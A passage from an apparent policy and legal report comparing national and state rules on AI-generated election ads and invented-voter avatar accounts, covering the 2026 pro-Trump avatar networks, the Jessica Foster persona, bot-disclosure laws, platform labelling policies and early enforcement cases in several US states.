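|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, ban | No | No | No | No | No |
| South Australia, ban (s 115B) | Only if she resembles a real person | Only if they resemble real people | Only if the voter resembles a real person | No | Only if the figure copies the supporter, whose written consent is a defence |
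| South Australia, AI statement (s 115C) | Yes | Yes | If its posts are electoral ads with AI media | Probably not | Yes |
| Brazil, ban (Article 9-C) | Yes | Yes | AI video and audio | No | Yes, despite consent |
| South Korea, 90-day ban | Yes | Probably | Realistic AI media | No | Yes |
| Philippines, 2025 elections | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a fake account | No | Yes |
| India, labels by online services | Yes | Probably | Realistic AI media | Probably not | Yes |
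| European Union, label | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes, with a lighter notice if evidently satirical | Only if the operator is paid or acts for a campaign | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading |

None of these rules clearly covers ads that use actors, so a party in Brazil that may not show an AI-generated nurse can still hire an actress to play one and say the same words.

### Countries that rely on older rules

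The British government has chosen not to legislate against synthetic campaign media as such. In November 2026, as Mortimer reported, ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians, which would not have covered the nurse ad. The Representation of the People Bill would widen the imprint rules, but the nurse ad already complies with them.

Australia's federal government committed to a law on truth in political advertising before the 2025 election, according to the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising* (2024). *Truth in Political Advertising* also cites polling by the Australia Institute in which 84 percent of Australians supported such laws. Federal election law still has no general requirement of truth. A party in Adelaide would therefore need an AI statement on the nurse ad in a state election, once section 115C is in force, but apparently not in a federal one.

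South Australia has had a truth-in-advertising law since 1985, and the Australian Capital Territory has had one since 2020. Such a law could cover both the nurse ad and the actor ad, because both make the false factual claim "I'm a local nurse." The campaign would probably reply that the ad is a dramatization or an opinion, a defense it could also raise with New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority.

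## Social media accounts run as invented voters

Truth-in-advertising laws, like most of the rules compared so far, apply to a particular ad that a sponsor publishes on a particular day. An avatar account instead lets followers get to know an invented voter over months, mostly through posts that have nothing to do with the election. By the time she recommends Lee, she may have shown them her kitchen, her dog and her tomatoes. Nobody pays a platform to show these posts, which by itself puts the account outside most rules on paid ads, and nobody outside the operation knows who runs it.

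The deception is hard to trace to any single post. A photograph of tomatoes misleads nobody about Lee, and real people post "I'm voting for Lee" every day. Followers are misled into thinking the account belongs to an actual voter, and they get that impression from all the posts together, so a label on the last one comes late. Unlike viewers of the nurse ad, followers can write to the invented voter, but the operator can reply with more invention or not reply at all.

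### The networks of 2026

In January 2026 the New York Times began tracking AI-generated TikTok posts that promoted Donald Trump's movement, and it found at least 304 accounts sharing them (Hsu, *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, reprinted in full by Malaysia's The Star). Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. An analyst at Alethea, a company that investigates online threats for businesses, found nine more on YouTube.

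Most of the avatars look like ordinary, if very good-looking, Americans who talk to the camera about abortion, the war in Iran or the singer Bad Bunny. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. None of the accounts the Times reviewed identified itself as AI-generated. Bots may have inflated the engagement, but based on the comments, researchers thought many users believed the avatars were real people.

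Repeated content exposed the networks. In three videos with the same clumsy caption, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each say, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." At least 13 accounts had the same garbled sentence in their profiles. The same characters, such as a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, appeared on several accounts, and some accounts followed each other.

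An operator who gave every invented voter her own face and phrases would leave far fewer of these traces, so the count of 304 is a minimum. Like the Wesleyan counts of AI ads, it probably misses the most convincing fakes. It is also a poor guide to the balance between the parties, because the Times set out to track pro-Trump posts. However, neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar network on the left. *Fervent and fake*, an AFP report in The Star, mentions anti-Trump AI accounts, but its example is a Facebook page caricaturing Trump on a tricycle in grubby clothes, not an invented voter.

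Some of the accounts were not building the long acquaintance that the avatar account relies on. The Times followed one from early February, when it started posting as a woman with brown hair and brown eyes. Over 37 videos the avatar changed six times, at one point becoming blonde and at another blue-eyed. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue lab, thought operators might make such small changes to appeal to particular audiences. The repeated changes look more like an attempt to find the version that gets the most views.

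On Truth Social, Trump reposted a video of one avatar, a platinum blonde who made unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor. She had more than 51,000 followers on TikTok. Her first two posts there, on 15 January, gave her a heavy foreign accent, but she had an American one the next day. People who first saw her in Trump's repost probably had even less reason than her followers to wonder whether she was real.

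Many of these posts aren't strictly endorsements, because Trump was not on the ballot in 2026. AFP describes one video of a teenage girl on a beach with the text "Trump is the future of America". A law on statements for or against a candidate would not apply to it, even if the law covered unpaid posts. Such posts may well help Republican candidates, but a prosecutor would have to identify which candidates they helped.

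### Who runs the accounts

Nobody has publicly identified the operators. Experts told Hsu it was difficult to say whether the accounts came from a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation, an experiment or something else. The Republican National Committee said it was not involved. The avatars' stilted English, such as calling Trump their favourite "presidont", suggests that some operators are abroad, but it does not distinguish a foreign government from a foreign spammer.

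TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, reported "zero indication of covert influence operations," and concluded that the operators were spammers looking for engagement. The company can presumably see technical records that outsiders can't, though it has an interest in the less alarming answer. Other evidence is consistent with its conclusion. AFP found a pro-Trump avatar on Instagram whose profile led to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. Daniel Schiff, the Purdue lab's other co-director, told AFP that many such influencers use politics "as a means rather than an end".

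Zuhair Lakhani, co-founder of Doublespeed, a startup that runs large numbers of synthetic influencers for advertisers, estimated that each pro-Trump post cost between $1 and $3 to generate. If all 304 accounts had posted 37 videos each, the total would have been roughly $11,000 to $34,000, a small fraction of what sponsors spent on the average AI ad in the Wesleyan count. Lakhani also said that Doublespeed had turned down political work from Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties, and that many other companies accept it. He sells the technology, so he has some reason to overstate demand, but if he is right, at least some political operators have looked for this kind of service.

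A spammer's fake accounts can mislead voters as much as a campaign's can. The motive still matters because many rules require an intent to influence a vote, and a spammer who would just as readily post about football may not have that intent.

### Jessica Foster

The best-known persona account of the year featured a single character, Jessica Foster, a blonde American soldier who first appeared in an Instagram video on Thanksgiving 2025. Four months later she had more than a million followers, according to *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*, a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. More than 50 photos and videos showed her beside a fighter jet, walking across a tarmac with Trump, and meeting Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi. Foster is a synthetic persona, and the images of these real men are deepfakes.

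The Army could find no record of her. Her insignia suggested she was a staff sergeant, a Ranger school graduate or a one-star general. Some of the roughly 100,000 comments identified her as AI-generated, but many more were admiring, and one follower asked, "Why do you NEVER reply?" The account had no AI label.

Foster's political posts drew an audience for paid subscriptions. Her Instagram profile first linked to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with pornographic performers, which removed her because it requires every creator to be a verified adult human. The profile then linked to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models and labels them as "generated or enhanced". Her Fanvue page invited people to subscribe for "special stuff" and promised a reply to every message, adding "i am not a robot" with a winking emoji.

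The operator never answered the Post's questions, but posted a new picture of Foster in the Strait of Hormuz after the paper asked for comment. AFP later described an Instagram account that showed a lifelike female soldier posing alongside Trump and reached nearly a million followers before its suspension. AFP didn't name the soldier, but the account was almost certainly Foster's, because AFP quoted the same remark by the investor Justine Moore that the Post had quoted about Foster.

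Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Post that the biggest risk is that anonymous operators will later use such accounts for propaganda. An operator who has gathered a million followers by selling photographs could start recommending candidates, or sell the account to someone who will, and followers would notice only that a woman they already liked was talking more about the election.

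### Similar material elsewhere

Research from Europe in 2026 documents fake accounts and invented people, but mostly separately. Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September, researchers found more than 8,500 suspicious accounts on X that followed Swedish political voices, according to Euronews' *Ponad 8500 podejrzanych kont przed wyborami w Szwecji* (2026). Accounts like these can make a politician look popular without posting anything, so they don't need faces or life stories. They are closer to the purchased followers in the US consumer rule than to the avatar account.

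A week later, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported on AI-generated demonstrations. Like an invented voter, an invented crowd makes a cause look popular, but its members have no names or followings. The nearest foreign parallel to Foster comes from Iran. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the BBC first reported on hundreds of AI-generated videos of female soldiers and pilots cheering on the Iranian military, although Iran bans women from combat roles.

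### Is an account with an invented face a bot?

California passed a law on deceptive bots in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. LegalFina's *Section § 17940* contains its definitions, and FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025) contains the offence, section 17941. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or "to influence a vote in an election". Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot is a complete defence.

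A "bot" is an automated account on which all or substantially all of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". The definition depends on who does the posting, so the avatar account is not a bot if its operator writes the prompts, picks the best video and uploads it, even if the voter in the videos is entirely synthetic.

The phrase "result of a person" is still loose. A person sets up every bot, so the phrase must mean something narrower, perhaps that a person decides on each post. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (Schwartz 2019) suggests that a customer service account might not be a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. The avatar networks probably fall between full automation and a person deciding on each post. Doublespeed advertises that one person can now do the work of a 30-person creator team, and it is unclear whether someone who glances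 at a hundred clips and approves them all has decided on each post. A prosecutor would also need evidence from inside the operation to show how much of the work software did.

If software runs the avatar account, posting "I'm voting for Lee" would fairly easily satisfy the deception requirements, because the operator hides the fact that no voter exists and the statement about her vote is false. "Lee is the future of this state" is a harder case. It is an opinion, and the only false part is the implication that a voter holds it. A court could treat the speaker's identity as part of the content, but then the second requirement would add almost nothing to the first.

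The last requirement is the aim of influencing a vote or a sale. The spammers TikTok described want views, which are neither. The commercial part of the law fits Foster better than the electoral part fits the networks. Her Fanvue page offered subscriptions and included a denial that she was a robot, so if software wrote her replies, the conduct was close to what the legislature had in mind. Fanvue's label might not help the operator, because it describes how the pictures were made and doesn't clearly disclose that a bot is answering the messages.

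The offence covers any public website or app, although Schwartz also thought that the law applied only to platforms with ten million or more users. The text uses that threshold to define an "online platform", a term that matters only in a clause saying that the law imposes no duty on those platforms' service providers.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. The law names no enforcer and sets no penalty, and Schwartz expected courts to decide that private people can't sue under it. The legislature estimated that the law would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which implied less than one full-time lawyer a year. An earlier version of the bill would have made platforms investigate users' reports of bots, but legislators dropped that requirement.

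In 2025 the California Assembly voted 77 to 2 for AB 410, a bill that would have redefined "bot". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have defined a bot as any account that a reasonable person could take for human and whose posts are substantially all produced by generative AI. It would also have removed the requirement of an intent to deceive and let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation. By itself, the new definition would cover an avatar account that a human runs by hand.

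But the bill required disclosure only from people who use a bot "to autonomously communicate". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explained that this amendment exempted bots with some form of human oversight. The operator who uploads each video would again have had no duty to disclose. A Senate committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025).

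The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) is better suited to invented voters. It requires anyone who uses a bot to solicit support for "any candidate, party or public question in an election" to disclose the bot at the outset, and the state doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive. Penalties start at $2,500 and rise to $10,000 for a third offence, and the Attorney General can seek a court order. Because the law covers parties as well as candidates, it could apply to an automated avatar that promotes Republicans in a year when Trump isn't running.

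Its definition of a bot is also wider, and includes an account whose posts are "not directly generated by a live natural person". A prosecutor could argue that even a hand-run account is a bot if a video model generates the invented voter's videos and the operator only requests them. The operator would answer that the law covers only an "automated" account, and that logging in and uploading a file is not automation. The operator's argument seems slightly better.

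### What the platforms require

Large platforms extended their political ad rules to cover invented people in 2023, which many legislatures have yet to do. Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) announced that verified election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". Since July 2024, advertisers have disclosed this content by ticking a box, and Google then adds the notice for some formats (Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024)).

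Meta's rule for political ads is the most explicit. It requires disclosure when a photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio, depicts "a realistic-looking person that does not exist", according to Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose if social or political ads are digitally*. That description fits the nurse ad exactly. The rule also covers the re-voiced ad, although SiliconANGLE (2023) reported an exemption for changes that are "inconsequential or immaterial" to the ad's claim. A campaign could argue that the face is immaterial when the opinion is real, but this argument would be weak if the ad showed a person in scrubs giving an accountant's opinion.

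These rules apply to ads. For unpaid posts, Meta (2026) requires users to label "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio" that someone has digitally created or altered, and may penalise those who don't. That wording doesn't mention still images, so the many photographs on an account like Foster's may not need a label from the user. Meta also adds its own "AI info" label when it detects AI content, partly by reading marks that some generators leave in their files.

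TikTok (2024) requires a label on AI-generated content that shows "realistic-appearing scenes or people", which covers both still images and invented people. Its rules also banned some content even with a label, including content that falsely shows public figures "making an endorsement, or being endorsed". If an avatar praises Lee beside a generated image of Lee, the video arguably shows a public figure falsely "being endorsed". If Lee isn't in the picture, the ban probably doesn't apply. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reports that TikTok has since adopted broader wording against content that is "misleading about matters of public importance". That could cover an invented voter in a video that shows no candidate, if TikTok chose to read it that way.

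| Rule | Applies to | What needs a label | Avatar account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, election ads | Paid ads | "real or realistic-looking people or events" | Not covered |
| Meta, political ads | Paid ads | Includes "a realistic-looking person that does not exist" | Not covered |
| Meta, other posts | Unpaid posts | "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio" | Video and audio covered, photographs apparently not |
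| TikTok, AI label | Posts generally | "realistic-appearing scenes or people" | Covered |

None of these labelling rules covers the actor ad.

### Labels and removals in practice

TikTok's rule required labels on the avatar networks' videos, but the accounts the Times reviewed had no AI identification. This shows that the rule depended on the honesty of the people it was meant to restrain. It doesn't show how often users comply, since networks that hide what they are will break the rule. Meta told the Times that AI-generated content can be hard to identify, especially as the technology changes.

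According to Euronews' *TikTok uruchamia narzędzia do wykrywania deepfake’ów przed wyborami w Europie* (2026), TikTok's newest detection tool launched in November ahead of elections in Europe and looks for deepfakes of public figures. It would not have helped detect invented voters.

Rules against spam and fake accounts did lead to removals. After the Times asked about the 304 accounts, TikTok said it was removing them as spam, and YouTube said it was reviewing the channels and closing those that broke its policies on spam and deceptive practices. These rules don't depend on AI or politics, so they can apply to an invented voter in any medium. But identical captions make an account look like spam, and a spam filter would have little to detect if an operator ran only one invented voter and never repeated phrases.

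The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2024, when the company acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts and estimated that about 3 percent of the remaining accounts were fake. The committee also cited a 2024 test in which Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues easily created AI-run accounts that social media platforms neither detected nor removed. The two findings are compatible if most of the removed accounts are crude ones made in bulk.

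OnlyFans' requirement that creators prove they are real adults was the rule that dealt most directly with Foster. A social network could require the same proof from accounts above a certain size that present themselves as local voters. It would not have to publish their names, so the real nurse who supports Lee under a pseudonym could still hide her identity from her hospital, although she would have to trust the platform with her name.

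Such a check would establish only that somebody exists. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, described a business of "ghost creators", in which paid actors perform AI-written scripts in nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, and reach millions of viewers. The actors would presumably pass an identity check, as would the real influencers in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026). In that undercover test, published days before the midterms, 35 percent of TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates without disclosing that they were paid.

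## How often election rules have been enforced

An election authority has to identify who is responsible for an invented voter and which rule they broke, while a platform can remove the persona as spam without knowing who made it. The authority's decision helps voters only if it comes before they vote.

Election rules on fabricated campaign material have rarely been enforced so far. In 2026, officials in Montana and Colorado decided four complaints about AI-generated campaign material and found the material to be satire each time. Complaints in Oregon and New York had no known result by early December. All of these complaints were about real people. The clearest record of penalties for false endorsements still comes from Minnesota's old endorsement law, which has led to fines of a few hundred dollars.

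### Four complaints that ended as satire

In the spring of 2026 a Montana political committee called Accountability in State Government sent voters mailers with altered photographs of real candidates. Its treasurer is Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator. The committee showed the candidates with pride flags and buttons and accused them of pushing a "woke agenda" with taxpayers' money, according to the Kiowa County Press article *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Christopher Gallus, received three complaints, on 28 April and 4 May.

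In *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*, Gallus (2026) told a federal court on 20 August, 114 days after the first complaints, that the mailers were satire. He mentioned the "oversized pronoun buttons" and the money flowing through fuel nozzles, and said he needed no further facts to decide. Bartel's side caused some of the delay. His lawyer asked for the first extension, and Gallus gave Bartel's lawsuit against the state over the law as one reason for waiting longer. Another was that the law was new and had no earlier decisions to follow.

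Gallus also explained that his office leans towards accepting any complaint that meets the basic requirements, so that voters without a lawyer are not at a disadvantage. This makes it easy to complain, but a sponsor can face an open case throughout a primary campaign over satire. Bartel's lawyers said the possible penalties included two years in prison. One of their firms, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, announced the outcome as a concession in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

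In September, Judge Susan Watters decided that Bartel still had good reason to fear enforcement. She barred the state from policing his committee's AI ads in the general election, according to *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026). Her order, issued about seven weeks before the vote, was the only court order in Montana that came in time for the election, and it protected the ads' sponsor.

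Colorado's case involved a ballot measure as well as a candidate. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed Proposition NN, which lets the state keep more tax revenue. It posted a 45-second AI video of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator who had sponsored the bill behind the measure. *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the video shows Kipp as a grocery clerk who won't give a customer change because management has decided to keep it to fund education. For about three seconds, a small line of on-screen text read, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

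The Institute released the video in June, but Colorado's law on deepfakes of candidates applies only in the 90 days before a general election. Kipp, who was running for re-election, complained on 5 August, 90 days before the vote. A state spokesperson said hers was the first complaint received in that period, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*.

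The state's Elections Division took up the case in September. It argued that the label was not clear and conspicuous, and that the video was political advocacy and parodied nothing Kipp had said or done. The Institute answered that no reasonable person would take the scene for real. The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed with the Division about the label but dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire, which it does not define. Kipp can't refile, and two other complaints are waiting for review. The only detailed account of the outcome is *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026), from Focal News, a small Denver site, though its description of the video and the complaint matches Wilson's story. Focal News published the report on 25 November, three weeks after voters approved Proposition NN.

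The law covers only deepfakes of candidates, so it would not have applied if the Institute had put an invented cashier in the video instead of Kipp. That change would have lost the joke about Kipp, but the Institute could also have made a sincere video in which an invented cashier says why she is voting against the measure. She would be a fabricated endorser in a ballot campaign, and although the video could not be defended as satire, this law would not require it to carry a label.

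### Complaints with no known result

Oregon's disclosure law took effect before the 2024 election but wasn't tested until 2026, when the Secretary of State's office opened two investigations. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes both. In one, officials are examining whether a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission used AI-generated images of herself without saying so. She presumably consented to the images, so officials seem to be treating the law as a protection for voters as well as for the people depicted. If so, the supporter's consent would not excuse an unlabelled re-voiced ad either.

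The other investigation concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who ran in the Republican primary for a seat in Congress. One of his AI videos shows Janelle Bynum, the Democrat who holds the seat, handing a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. Another shows Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek menacing children in an apparent Satanic ritual, with Kotek's eyes glowing red. That video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July. On 15 May, Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different district, asked for an investigation. Lockwood lost the primary that month, and the state was still investigating in July. If officials conclude that he broke the law, they have to go to court, where a judge could fine him up to $10,000. Lockwood denies any violation and says the law exempts satire.

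Oregon requires disclosure of "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" when what it shows did not happen. Lockwood's demons don't meet that definition, because a reasonable person would not believe they are real. The nurse ad might well meet it, because a reasonable viewer would believe that the woman in scrubs is a real person. But "a real individual" could also mean a particular real person, as Texas's wording probably does, in which case the law would not cover the nurse ad. Lockwood's case is unlikely to settle the question even if it reaches a judge, because it involves two well-known people, Bynum and Kotek.

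Two weeks before the November election, Oregon received another complaint, about a photograph posted by a political action committee called Don't Rank Julia. It showed Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for Multnomah County chair, looking grey, joyless and considerably older, and closely resembled a frame from a television interview she gave in 2023. The file's metadata included the words "made with Google AI", according to OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026), and two detection services also indicated that AI was used. The anonymous designer replied, through a donor to the committee, that the editing was done "in Photoshop, not AI".

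That excuse works only if the law is limited to AI. Viewers see the same false picture of Brim-Edwards whichever program the designer used. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University, whose team ran the label experiments, argued in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) that the rules should apply whatever tool is used. If the worry is deception, he said, "it shouldn't matter if it's AI-generated or Photoshop-generated or an actor".

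In three cases, reporters prompted changes before any authority did. The committee took the photograph off its website, but left it on Instagram, after OPB told the donor about the complaint. Bruce Blakeman's campaign in New York added an AI tag to its cartoon in May after City & State asked about it. TikTok started removing its avatar networks after the New York Times asked about them.

Reporters can be wrong, though. In October the Oregon Journalism Project retracted a story that had called a viral video of Nafisa Fai, a Washington County commissioner, a deepfake. It had published a manipulated image that someone gave it, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026). An agency that could order removals within a day might have acted on the same evidence and suppressed a genuine recording two weeks before an election.

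In New York, officials are not known to have acted on Andrew Cuomo's "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani" video, and City & State still called the law untested seven months later. The next chance to enforce it came on 10 August, when Jay Jacobs, the state Democratic chair, filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections about Blakeman's ads. Newsday had identified at least 17 Blakeman videos, posted between 1 January and 17 July, that seemed to contain AI-generated content. Many of his AI ads ended with a disclosure, but some had none.

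Jacobs argued that the ads use Governor Kathy Hochul's image to show her saying and doing things she has not, according to Kovac (2026) in *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads*. He also told the board not to let a campaign that broke the law collect public matching funds. Since the label rule sets no fine for a missing label, the threat to this money may have been the stronger part of the complaint. The board declined to comment. "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny," Blakeman said in a New York Post story by Cruz (2026), *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads*. He promised to continue, and Cole describes a later video in the style of a prescription drug commercial, again starring Hochul and Mamdani.

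One of Blakeman's ads is the closest recorded American case to the criminals ad. Cruz reports that, in the ad, an AI version of Hochul gets enthusiastic endorsements from illegal migrants, lobbyists and a drug dealer called "White Boy Rej". New York's definition covers invented scenes, so in principle Jacobs could have complained that these endorsements never took place, but the reported complaint was about Hochul's likeness.

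Jackson reports that Michigan's law has been used in one case, a lawsuit by a state Senate candidate who objected to a false portrayal.

### Missing authorisation statements and the FEC

A missing authorisation statement is much easier to spot than a synthetic face. On 26 May 2026 the Montana Republican Party texted 36,040 people in 36 legislative districts without saying who had sent the messages, one of which accused opponents of taking "dark money". The party noticed the mistake itself, and Churchill reported it to Gallus's office two days later (*MTGOP Report re Attribution*, 2026).

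The FEC is responsible for enforcement in federal elections, but it was unable to act throughout the midterm campaign. The commission has six seats and needs four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. It lost its quorum in April 2025, after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had wanted clearer guidance on deepfakes. A third Republican left later to run for Congress. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* reported in October 2026 that two members remained, during what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

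The staff still published finance reports and flagged problems such as excessive contributions. But the commission built up more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026). In February, Trump had chosen two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, for the open seats. The Senate Rules Committee did not hold its hearing on them until 17 November, as Greenwood's *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks* (2026) reported, and the full Senate scheduled its vote for 7 December. If both are confirmed, the commission will have four members again five weeks after the election, two Democrats and two Republicans. Critics have long complained that its deliberations end in partisan deadlock.

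In 2024 the FEC chose to handle deepfakes case by case instead of writing a rule, but by the following spring it couldn't decide any cases. A committee that left the disclaimer off a paid video in October 2026 can still be penalized until the five-year time limit expires in 2031, but a penalty after the election comes too late to help the people who voted in it.

The nurse ad would have been safe even with six commissioners in their seats, because it names its sponsor and impersonates no campaign.

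### Cases in other countries

The enforcement cases closest to fabricated endorsers are the South Korean election commission's complaints over the AI-generated newsreaders on YouTube and over Park Seong-jin's fake TIME report. Park withdrew more than three months before the vote. His is the only case here that involved both an invented person and a candidate who left the race before anyone voted, though the complaint was about the false story, not the invented anchor.

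The Brazilian court's ruling on the Leitão video and the Australian commission's finding on Abbie Chatfield's podcast are single decisions, so they don't show how often either country enforces its rules. In the table, "missing" means that a total, result or date is not known.

| Case | Who the material showed | Result | Before the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, three complaints, 2026 | Real candidates | Commissioner found satire | After the primary, before the general election |
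| Colorado, Kipp, 2026 | Real candidate | Dismissed as satire | Reported three weeks after |
| Colorado, two more complaints | Missing | Awaiting review | No |
| Oregon, Deschutes County candidate, 2026 | The candidate herself | Under investigation in July, then missing | Missing |
| Oregon, Lockwood, 2026 | Real politicians | Under investigation in July, then missing | Not before his primary |
| Oregon, Brim-Edwards photograph, 2026 | Real candidate | Photograph off the website, official result missing | Missing |
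| New York, Cuomo, 2025 | Real candidate and invented supporters | No official action known | No |
| New York, Blakeman, 2026 | Real politicians, with invented endorsers in one ad | Missing | Missing |
| Michigan, state Senate candidate | Real candidate | Lawsuit, result missing | Missing |
| Minnesota, *Niska* and *Miller* (no AI) | A real party, falsely named as endorser | Fines of $600 and $250 | Missing |
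| Montana Republican texts, 2026 (no AI) | Nobody | Party reported itself, result missing | Missing |
| South Korea, ten YouTube videos | Invented newsreaders, real candidates | Complaint filed, result missing | Missing |
| South Korea, Park, 2026 | Invented newsreader | Complaint filed, candidate withdrew | Yes |
| South Korea, 2025 and 2026 totals | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Brazil, Leitão video | Real celebrities | Court applied the ban, penalty missing | Missing |
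| Brazil, October 2026 totals | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| India, takedown orders | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Australia, Chatfield, 2025 | Real podcaster and politicians | No authorisation needed | Missing |
| United Kingdom, imprint penalties | Missing | Missing | Missing |

### Why there are so few cases

Campaigns may mostly obey the rules. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored Michigan's law, credits it with preventing worse fakes than the broad jokes the state has seen, such as realistic videos of politicians making damaging statements. He may be right about that kind of fake, but there is little sign that campaigns obey disclosure rules. In Britain, only 5.7 percent of the campaign material that needed an imprint in 2024 met all the requirements. In the Wesleyan Media Project's October count, 73 percent of 220 AI ads, or about 160, had no AI label. But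 the state cases in the table total only eleven complaints and lawsuits over AI material in 2026, counting Michigan's.

Many of those 160 ads were probably lawful, because some ran in states without a law and others showed nothing that a law covers. The complaints and the ads also seem to overlap very little. The Project counts only paid ads, but where the reports describe the material in a complaint, it is a social media post, a mailer or a photograph on a website.

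Narrow laws clearly help explain the enforcement record on invented endorsers. In Colorado, anyone who believes the state's deepfake statute has been violated may file a complaint, according to FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-46-104* (2025). A hearing officer can impose a civil penalty, and candidates can also sue, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 HB1147* (2024). But the statute covers deepfakes of candidates, so it doesn't apply to the nurse ad.

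The lack of a plaintiff explains less than New York's rule on lawsuits might suggest, because many partisans are willing to complain to officials. Doyle was running in another district, Jacobs chairs a party, and Bobbie Regan, who complained about the Brim-Edwards photograph, is a political consultant who had donated to Brim-Edwards. None of them appeared in the material.

These partisans could compare the picture with a real person. Regan's complaint begins its case with "those of us who know Julia", who could see at once that the scowl was wrong. Nobody knows the nurse, so nobody can make that comparison. In New York, where the label rule does cover her, a rival's supporters could write to the board, but they would first have to suspect that she doesn't exist. Detection is probably a bigger problem than who may sue, and it would remain even if every state adopted New York's definition.

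Enforcement against anonymous operators is harder to assess. The sponsor is known in Kipp's case and in all the cases from Montana, Oregon and New York. This could be because authorities can't reach people who hide, or because nobody has asked them to try. No election authority is known to have opened a case over the pro-Trump avatar networks, so there is no evidence of whether one would have found the operators. For the avatar account, it is plausible but untested that authorities couldn't reach whoever was behind it.

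Slow procedure is the explanation with the best evidence. Kipp filed on the first day the law allowed, and the 90-day period ended before anyone reported a decision. Montana took almost four months to rule on mailers that Gallus could judge by looking at them. These were early cases under new laws, and later ones may go faster. But a process that takes months would do little to deter a campaign from running the nurse ad in the last two weeks before an election.

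Weak agencies explain the federal enforcement record but only part of the states' record. Officials in Oregon, Montana and Colorado all acted on the complaints they received, and Colorado's officials took their case to a hearing and lost. The penalties in these states are small for rich sponsors. Oregon's maximum of $10,000 is less than 2 percent of the roughly $620,000 that sponsors had spent on the average AI ad in the October count.

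Satire was the deciding reason in all four finished complaints under the AI laws, and both Lockwood and Blakeman rely on it. People tend to notice and complain about the loudest and most absurd material, which is also the easiest to defend as satire. A campaign could not plausibly call the nurse ad satire, but nobody would have singled it out for complaint. The first case about an ad like that will probably start with a leak from inside the campaign or with metadata that somebody forgot to remove.

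## Which rules on invented endorsers free speech law would allow

If a leak exposed an invented endorser, such as a fictional nurse, her sponsor in the United States could still argue that the First Amendment bars the state from punishing the lie. The amendment protects political speech most strongly and covers many deliberate falsehoods. No court seems to have applied it to a fabricated endorser yet. The closest guidance comes from older cases about other lies and anonymous leaflets, and from recent rulings on deepfake laws, most of which have gone against the states.

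### What the older cases decide

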